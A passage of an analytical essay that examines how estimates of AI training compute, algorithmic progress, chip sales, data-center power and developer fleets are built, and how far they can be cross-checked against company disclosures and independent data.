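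Scale could explain the rest. In the retraining experiments, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically, at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and data accounts for most of the other 28 percent. If scale does explain the rest, much of the measured yearly progress came from applying a few old ideas at increasing scale.

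*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A stays at 10²⁶ while training compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, capability rises 100-fold. The standard calculation divides out the tenfold increase in compute and attributes the remaining tenfold to new algorithms, even though the algorithms have not changed.

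Ho objects to relying too much on scale because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. He estimates total software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and stresses how uncertain the estimate is.

### Different data or different definitions?

The table compares the main estimates.

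| Estimate | Compute reduction per year | What it measures | Source of compute figures | Imputed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Parameters and data sizes | Can't enter |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6-fold (1 to 50) | Frontier capability, mostly pre-training | Epoch | No exclusion described |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | Epoch, with corrections | Mostly removed by the confidence filter |
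| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.2-fold at 10²³ FLOP | Tested designs, with data gains from the literature | Its own training runs, with Epoch's trend for the frontier | Could affect only the trend |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.4-fold | Average progress shared by all developers | Parameters and tokens, mostly collected by hand | Not used, but some inputs are outside guesses |

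Definitions and methods seem to explain more of the spread than the data do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies several methods to much the same data. Estimating the slope from all models gives a 2.7-fold gain a year at the capability frontier, the main method gives 6-fold, and a simple regression on compute and date gives 20-fold. Compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so regression can't easily separate their effects on performance.

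Fitting lines through the models that used the least compute at each capability level, as Scher did, gives a median of about 10-fold with Epoch's capability scale and 16-fold with the Artificial Analysis index. Changing the capability measure therefore changes the result by a factor of 1.6, while changing the method on one capability scale changes it by a factor of more than 7. But both versions use Epoch's compute figures, so their rough agreement does not show whether those figures are right.

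Mertens and colleagues used mostly separate compute figures, and their estimate also depended on which models they included. They calculated compute for 809 models with the short formula, using token counts from model papers and other sources. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. When only the 122 models from major developers were included, the gain was about 2.2-fold over the same period and not statistically significant.

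For large closed models, they relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. They put GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch's current figure, and concluded that it was an unusually inefficient model for OpenAI. Using Epoch's figure with the same regression coefficients would remove more than half of that inefficiency. Their main findings held when they removed the LifeArchitect estimates.

Agreement between estimates also needs careful interpretation, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar numbers: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain calculated from falling prices for using models. The first measures how well models predict text, and the last measures the cost of running them, so the three numbers could match even if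 one were badly wrong about what it measures. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote the papers behind the first and last numbers, as well as the one by Mertens and colleagues.

Policy papers sometimes merge the definitions. *The Closing Window* (2026) combines the pre-training and catch-up estimates into a single range, in which the compute needed to reach a capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a regulator deciding when to lower a compute threshold. A capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁵ after about 25 months at 3-fold a year, or after about 7 months at 60-fold a year.

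## Do chip and data-center figures provide a separate check?

Estimates of chip sales, data centers and company chip fleets start from revenue, electricity and buildings, so they could expose errors that estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency share. They are best at catching training figures that are too high, because a developer can't use more chips than it has access to. Figures that are too low are much harder to catch, since a fleet big enough for a huge training run is also big enough for a small one. Epoch AI compiles most of the public chip and data-center datasets as well as its model database, so the independence of this check depends on which inputs they share.

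### Chip sales

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, doesn't regularly publish how many of each type it sells. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database, the researchers take the revenue that Nvidia reports for AI computing each quarter, split it between chip types using remarks from earnings calls, and divide by an average price:

chips sold = compute revenue × share for that chip type / average price

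In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97 percent of that came from hardware, and 80 percent of the hardware revenue came from H100s and H200s at about $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of them. Using Epoch's price range for that year, $25,000 to $32,000, the estimate would be between 2.5 million and 3.2 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers instead would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of the world total. This comparison is a weaker test for the older chips, because Epoch raised its price ranges for them partly in response to Huang's statement.

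Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and allows for Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates about $12,000 for the TPUv7, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 1.5 times as many chips. For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates.

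Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals for most of its chip sales estimates, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they include chips that owners have since retired. Epoch expects both limitations to have little effect because recent sales are much larger than older ones.

Amazon's chips show how an error can pass from one dataset to another. In January 2026 Epoch had no sales figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it relied heavily on its own estimates for two Amazon data-center sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, which probably held about a million of the chips. Epoch had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was, and published a total of 2.5 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate for the two sites may have been about right, but the guess about their share had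 added roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents to the world total.

### Clusters and data centers

Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset, originally called AI Supercomputers, lists individual computing systems. In 2025 Epoch reported that the performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year and that the United States owned about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China 15 percent.

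According to Epoch AI, the clusters dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the combined performance of the world's GPU clusters. At 15 percent coverage, the American systems in it amount to 11 percent of the world total, and the dataset doesn't show who owns the other 85 percent. Customs records offer a largely separate check. Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The two sources cover different periods, but their agreement suggests that the clusters dataset isn't badly skewed toward American systems.

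Epoch used chip sales to estimate that global AI compute doubles every seven months, so the low coverage doesn't apply to that rate. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions, which relayed the coverage estimate, mistakenly credited the rate to Epoch's clusters and data-center databases.

The data-center dataset draws on company statements as well as satellite images and permits. The 80 percent interval for its estimates usually extends a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI uses the dataset to find that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

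That matches the doubling time for chip sales, but the match depends partly on which years are counted. The 3.3-fold yearly rate (90 percent interval 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold) is the slope of a line that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes 2023, when Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold. Since 2024, sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The largest sites have therefore grown faster than chip sales as a whole over the years that the data-center record covers.

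### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

All these datasets can express capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An Nvidia A100 counts as 0.32, a Trainium2 as 0.67 and a Blackwell B200 as 2.5. Epoch has also defined the unit using 16-bit speeds, as in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024). For most chips the two definitions give the same ratio, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed.

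The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch counts both as 1. It also counts the B300 the same as the B200, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more.

Memory matters most when a chip generates text. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 2 trillion bytes from memory each second, and a model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters for each token. Generating one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 0.0002 seconds of arithmetic. Reading the parameters takes 0.05 seconds, which is 250 times as long. A chip that serves many users at once can read the parameters once to generate a token for each of them, but it also has to keep each user's conversation in memory, and AI agents produce very long ones. A chip with faster or larger memory can therefore serve more agents even if its maximum number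 of operations per second is no higher.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Because of this change of unit, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows capacity growing 4.6-fold a year for agentic inference (doubling every 5.5 months) but only 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations (doubling every 8.7 months).

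Both rates use the same chip sales data, so an error in the number of chips would affect both. The higher rate is more useful for forecasting how many agents companies can run, and the lower one for estimating how much pre-training the world's chips could do.

No index of individual chips can fully capture how a data center uses them. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a system in which Nvidia assigns one group of chips to the memory-heavy part of inference and another to the compute-heavy part. This raises utilization without changing any chip's peak speed. Direct measurements can capture such effects. *About InferenceX* describes one source of these measurements, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs on different chips and software. The benchmark includes a long coding task for agents.

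### The missing months behind 17.1 million

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In its figures, the total grew by 3.9 million in the third quarter and only 0.5 million in the fourth, which would mean sales fell by 87 percent.

The cause is probably incomplete data for the fourth quarter. The Index uses data from February 12, 2026. In the January 28 version of Epoch AI's sales table, the estimates for Nvidia end on October 26 and those for Google on November 2, because they follow fiscal quarters that end on those dates. Epoch AI marks these rows as incomplete, and AMD has no fourth-quarter row. Only the rows for Amazon and Huawei are complete, and they total 0.52 million. Adding them to the earlier quarters gives 17.06 million, so the Index's chart probably omits the incomplete rows.

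The Index's figure for the rated power of all these chips, 11.8 gigawatts, seems to differ in its treatment of the quarter by including the incomplete rows. The same table adds up to 11.8 gigawatts with those rows and 11.3 without them.

The next table shows how each treatment affects the totals. The missing months are filled in by assuming that Nvidia and Google kept selling at the same daily rate until the end of December and that AMD sold as much as it did in the third quarter.

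| Treatment of the fourth quarter | Total at the end of 2025 | Rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the incomplete rows | 17.1 million | 11.3 GW |
| Include them as they are | 18.1 million | 11.8 GW |
| Extend them to the end of December | 20.7 million | 13.1 GW |
| Extend them and use Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | 19.9 million | 12.6 GW |

The Index's last total is close to Epoch AI's later estimate but about 15 percent lower, even though it includes 0.7 million H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips that probably didn't exist. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, gives about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

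An error of 15 percent is small by the standards of training-compute estimates, and at 3.3-fold growth a year it shifts dates by less than two months. It matters more for estimates of growth. The stock was about 6.9 million at the end of 2024, so the Index's total implies 2.5-fold growth in 2025, while Epoch AI says the stock tripled. A line fitted to 16 quarters of sales would also understate growth if the last quarter was 0.5 million instead of about 4.1 million, lowering the yearly rate by about a sixth, for example from 3.3-fold to 2.7-fold. The Index gives the same 3.3-fold rate as Epoch, so it avoided this error.

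The missing months also affect the 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity that UNU repeated, because that figure is 2.5 times the 11.8 gigawatts of rated power. Other publications carry older totals. In January 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch's first total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of the increase from that total to 17.1 million in the Index and 20 million in May comes from revisions and from how much of 2025 each total covers, rather than from a few months' growth in the world's AI compute.

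### From chips to gigawatts

The multiplier of 2.5 also deserves a check, since Epoch AI says that a data center typically draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch's figures for individual servers suggest that the right multiplier depends on the chip:

1. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but its share of a server's power is 1,275 watts.
2. Network switches and other computing equipment add about 14 percent, which brings it to 1,453 watts.
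3. Cooling and power conversion add perhaps another 20 percent, for a total of about 1,740 watts, or 2.5 times the rated power.

A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system is rated at 1,200 watts, and the same steps give about 2,510 watts, or 2.1 times that. Stanford HAI's multiplier therefore suits data centers full of H100s but is probably too high for newer ones.

Multiplying the corrected 12.6 gigawatts of rated power by 2 gives about 25 gigawatts, and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 31. The Index's estimate of 29.6 gigawatts falls within that range, partly because the missing months lower it and the high multiplier raises it.

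### How much compute each developer uses

Chip sales don't show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. For its AI Chip Users dataset, Epoch AI estimated how many H100-equivalents five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosures of power capacity |
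| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity, and Amazon's data centers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its Colossus data centers |

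The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Comparing that with the world total requires an assumption about how long companies take to install chips they have bought. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would have had 38 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

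The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia sold, with a delay for installation, and dividing the power by the watts each type of chip needs.

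The mix of chips makes a large difference. Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's power, after small adjustments, is 1,950 megawatts. That would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 at 1,453 watts, or 2.4 million if every chip were a Blackwell in a GB200 system, at 2,090 watts and 2.5 H100-equivalents each. The data on the mix come from Epoch's own sales database, so an error there would also affect the OpenAI estimate.

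OpenAI's gigawatt figures are also somewhat ambiguous. Epoch assigns a 90 percent probability that they cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling, the fleet at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million.

Epoch's researchers checked the power-based estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. They estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by the price of renting a chip. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from power. This is a better test than most in the field because the two methods use different inputs, with spending and prices in one and watts and chip mix in the other.

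The figures for Anthropic agree less well. OpenAI's memo to its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. OpenAI also had an interest in how its competitor looked to investors, though it isn't obvious whether a higher or lower figure would have suited it.

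### Inputs shared with training estimates

The chip and fleet estimates use several inputs that estimates of a model's training compute don't need, and vice versa. The table compares them.

| Input | Chips and fleets | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, chip prices and cloud spending | Yes | No |
| Power disclosures, satellite images and permits | Yes | Rarely |
| Peak speeds from Epoch's hardware catalog | Yes | Yes, in the hardware method |
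| Company statements about particular data centers | Yes | Yes, for some models |
| Utilization | No | Yes, in the hardware method |
| Parameters, tokens and benchmark scores | No | Yes |

The revenue evidence is therefore mostly separate from the evidence about models. If Epoch has misjudged the price of an H100, its estimates of chip sales will be wrong, but its estimate of a model's training compute from parameters and tokens won't change.

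Utilization doesn't affect the number of chips, so a chip count can't be used to check it. Anyone who converts a fleet into FLOP has to assume a utilization rate, and if they use Epoch's usual 30 to 50 percent, the result depends on the same assumption as many training estimates.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly in line with the four- to fivefold growth in the compute used to train the largest language models. The two figures come from mostly different evidence, so their agreement is some confirmation. But OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while R&D's share of compute spending fell from roughly three-quarters to half, so the compute available for R&D probably grew only about threefold. OpenAI could still have trained a model with five times as much compute, but only by giving a single run a bigger share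 of its R&D compute.

### What a fleet shows about one training run

A developer's fleet sets an upper limit on its training runs:

largest possible run = H100-equivalents × peak speed of an H100 × utilization × training time

The table applies this to OpenAI's fleet at the end of each year. It assumes a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 percent utilization and a 90-day run.

| End of | Disclosed power | H100-equivalents | Run using the whole fleet | Run using a tenth of it |
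|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These limits can rule out some published figures, such as the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so it could have trained it on roughly the fleet it had at the end of 2024, at most. That entire fleet would have taken about 300 days to do that much computation, or 150 days using 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. OpenAI was also running ChatGPT and its experiments on the same chips, so the figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch's estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is plausible, since a third of the fleet could have done it in 90 days.

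A single data center can set a limit in the same way. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Running continuously until xAI released Grok 4 in July, it could have supplied about 670 million H100-hours. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million, or 37 percent of that. If Epoch had estimated a billion hours, the data-center record would have shown that something was wrong, but it can't show whether the true number was 150 million or 350 million, or whether xAI reached the high utilization that Epoch's FLOP figure implies.

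OpenAI's power figures also don't show how many chips worked on the same run, how long the run lasted or whether it took place at all. The fleet is spread over many sites that would be difficult to connect for one run, so the practical limit is lower than the one in the table. The figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Those chips could add up to about 25 percent, but OpenAI can't use them for training.

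For 2026, the limits set by chip and data-center figures are too loose to show whether the largest training runs are still growing fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. A run that size would take about 90 percent of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for 90 days, but Epoch AI expects the fleet to roughly quadruple during 2026, so the run would then take less than a quarter of it. With that many chips, OpenAI could keep up with the trend, train something far smaller, or use the extra chips for experiments and inference, and its total power would be the same in each case.

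## Have the shared figures been tested against outside evidence?

Few of the shared figures have been tested against a number that the estimator didn't have, such as one the developer disclosed later. In the tests so far, estimates based on a model's published design or hardware are usually within a factor of two of the comparison figure. Estimates based on benchmark scores or on guesses about the training have sometimes been off by a factor of three to six.

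### The 2018 trend and the 2022 dataset

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez charted 15 results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The results run from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues later fitted trends to a larger set of models from a period that includes those years.

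| Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero, OpenAI's list | 15 | 3.4 months |
| AlexNet to AlphaZero, 2022 dataset | 31 | 3.7 months |
| The same, without unusually large models | 24 | 4.5 months |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| AlexNet to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

An analysis of twice as many models gave nearly the same result for the same years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. This suggests that OpenAI's choice of 15 models didn't create the trend. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's estimation methods and both records end with the AlphaGo programs.

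The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than for either half because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. AlphaGo Zero and a few other very large runs pulled up the end of the first line, so the growth OpenAI measured was fast partly because its data stopped when it did.

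Later models provided a stricter test of OpenAI's trend. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, it would have doubled more than ten times. The forecast could be wrong even if all 15 estimates were right, so the extrapolation needs to be checked separately from the data.

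### Two estimates of the same model

Amodei and Hernandez published two estimates for each of five models, one from counting operations and one from chips and training time. The table shows both estimates, recalculated from their published factors. The last column shows the utilization at which the two would be equal.

| Model | FLOP from counting | FLOP from chip time | Utilization they assumed | Utilization that fits both |
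|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 33% | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 46% |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 32% |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 50% | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 33% | 24% |

The two estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models while writing its own guide and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7. Both comparisons used models with unusually complete documentation, so they show how well the methods work when the inputs are known.

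The recalculation also revealed an error in OpenAI's figure for Seq2Seq, a translation model. The factors OpenAI printed multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the total it printed is 7.3 × 10¹⁸. This error hardly affects a trend that covers a 300,000-fold increase, but it would carry over into any work that copied the total.

Developers' measurements of utilization vary more than the usual assumption of 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's guide cites 25 percent for GPT-3, 39 percent for Google's GShard, and 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization reached 43 to 52 percent. The assumption is a reasonable middle value, but it can be wrong by a factor of about two for a particular model.

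Amodei and Hernandez also confirmed most of their figures with the people who had built the models. Few developers of the largest models would now confirm such figures for an outsider.

### Estimates and developers' disclosures

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning models. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training the model took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The cost estimate is much further off, at $2.9 million compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, because it uses a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek's figures imply $2.

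The same model is a good test of the hardware method. Epoch AI calculated that about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies a utilization of around 23 percent, measured against the H800's speed for 8-bit numbers. If DeepSeek had disclosed only the chip-hours and the number format, the usual utilization assumption of 30 to 50 percent would have given 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times too high.

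DeepSeek's later disclosure about R1 exposed a larger error. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company first revealed R1's training cost, $294,000, when Nature published the peer-reviewed paper in September 2025. The cost of the base model, about $6 million, came on top of that. The technical appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the underlying numbers:

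1. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours.
2. Training R1 took the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours.
3. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours.
4. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which cost $294,000 at $2 each.

One 2025 estimate was that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. DeepSeek reported figures that work out to 3.6 percent of the pre-training chip-hours. The estimate was therefore more than five times too high, and probably further off in FLOP, because chips usually run at lower utilization during reinforcement learning. Leaving this stage out would lower R1-Zero's total by about 3 percent, not the 17 percent implied by the estimate. DeepSeek's hours don't seem to include its earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

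Epoch's estimates of chip sales can also be compared with company disclosures. Epoch's figure for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times Amazon's own. Its figures for Nvidia's chips were within about 15 percent of Nvidia's, though Epoch had already adjusted some prices in response to Nvidia's statement.

Epoch's estimate of the energy a ChatGPT query uses also held up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated the estimate, and that Google's figure for its Gemini models was similar. Altman has access to the real data but also has an interest in reporting a low number. Google's figure describes a different product, so it supports the general size of the estimate more than the exact value.

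### Testing estimates from benchmark scores

Epoch AI tested its score-based method by hiding the compute of models whose developers had published enough detail, then estimating it from their scores.

| Hidden model | Compute from technical details | Estimate from scores | Estimate divided by the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
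| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, hidden together: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Five of the seven estimates are too high, and the largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, whose developer is known for efficient training. Overestimates would be expected when a developer's methods are better than those the curves are based on.

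A remark by Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, allows a loose check of the compute estimate for one closed model. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimated from the model's benchmark scores that training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $40 million to $67 million on H100s at 30 to 50 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. His remark is consistent with that range, but it is vague enough that it would also fit an estimate half as large.

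### Revised figures

The score-based method did worst on GPT-4.5, whose figure Epoch AI later raised from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware evidence, which Epoch took partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, shows that the first figure was too low. The smallest and shortest run that fits this evidence, on 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 30 percent utilization, comes to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle values of Epoch's ranges for chips and days, at 40 percent utilization, give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

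GPT-4.5 probably scored lower than expected for its size. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A method that infers size from scores will underestimate the size of a large model that performs below expectations.

Revisions like this one are hard to track. Epoch AI publishes a changelog for the database's documentation, but its three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, describe changes to definitions and presentation, and none records a new figure for a particular model. To find out whether a model's entry has changed, a reader has to compare a saved copy of the database with the current one.

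The revision also matters for Epoch's best-known finding about a closed model. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, on the following evidence:

- Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made it possible to cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match $200 million and $2 million.
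- Applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and customers had expected a model called GPT-5 for almost two years.
- Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

These arguments make a smaller run likely, but none of them measures GPT-5's compute, and the margin depends on the figure for GPT-4.5. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 had used only 6.4 × 10²⁵, a GPT-5 run of that size would have nearly matched it. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁶, GPT-5 would have needed about six times that much compute to tie, so the finding is fairly safe. Epoch also noted that the comparison could change if a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data and that model's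 compute were counted. Transformer's article repeats the finding and credits Epoch, so it adds no evidence.

### Figures compiled by others

Epoch's estimates draw on several of the series that look like outside checks on them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. At one-third utilization, that comes to 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵. The two figures probably match because they come from the same leak.

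Inflection, another AI developer, wrote that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which gives a slightly different check on Epoch's GPT-4 estimate. With that estimate, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its weaker predecessor. Epoch entered 10²⁵ for both models. If that is right for Inflection-2.5, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. But Inflection may have learned GPT-4's compute from the same reports as everyone else.

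Epoch also uses company filings. Denain and Wu call stock-exchange filings their best source so far for R&D spending, and they hope for more filings when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. Filings can be used to check estimates that Epoch published earlier, but not estimates based on those same filings.

Epoch checked the reported figures for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending against the company's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50 percent, which is plausible, but a margin of 40 or 60 percent would be plausible too.

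The International Energy Agency's data may go the other way and draw on Epoch's.

### One database or several

A shared database makes errors easier to find. Epoch publishes its reasoning for individual estimates, provides a form for reporting mistakes and thanks a reader in its guide for spotting one. Scher could trace his implausible 200-fold rate to a few wrong entries because the data were public. If the data had been in ten private spreadsheets, he would have had to find similar mistakes in each, and most users would never have heard about them.

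The disadvantage of sharing data is that an unnoticed error reaches everyone who uses it. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had received few suggested corrections since making their data public, and that they expected wrong calculations to be a significant source of error. The small number of corrections could mean that the data had few mistakes or that few people had checked it. Copying figures is much easier than checking them. For example, AI Impacts, a research group, republished OpenAI's 2018 trend with a note that it had not verified the calculations.

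A free database also gives others little reason to build their own. Sevilla and colleagues drew on three trackers for their dataset, which improved its coverage but made those trackers less useful as checks on it. Mertens and colleagues showed that it is possible to rebuild such a database, at least for models with published details.

A smaller audit would bring much of the benefit. If a second team estimated the compute of 50 randomly chosen entries without looking at Epoch's figures and found no serious errors, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of all entries had one. The team would need to check the most influential entries, such as Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, separately, because a random sample of 50 would probably miss them. An audit also couldn't test assumptions that both teams share, so it would be most useful if the second team had its own evidence.

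### How to tell whether two charts are independent

Two charts that agree may be repeating one source, and two that disagree may differ only in date or definition. Five checks usually settle the question:

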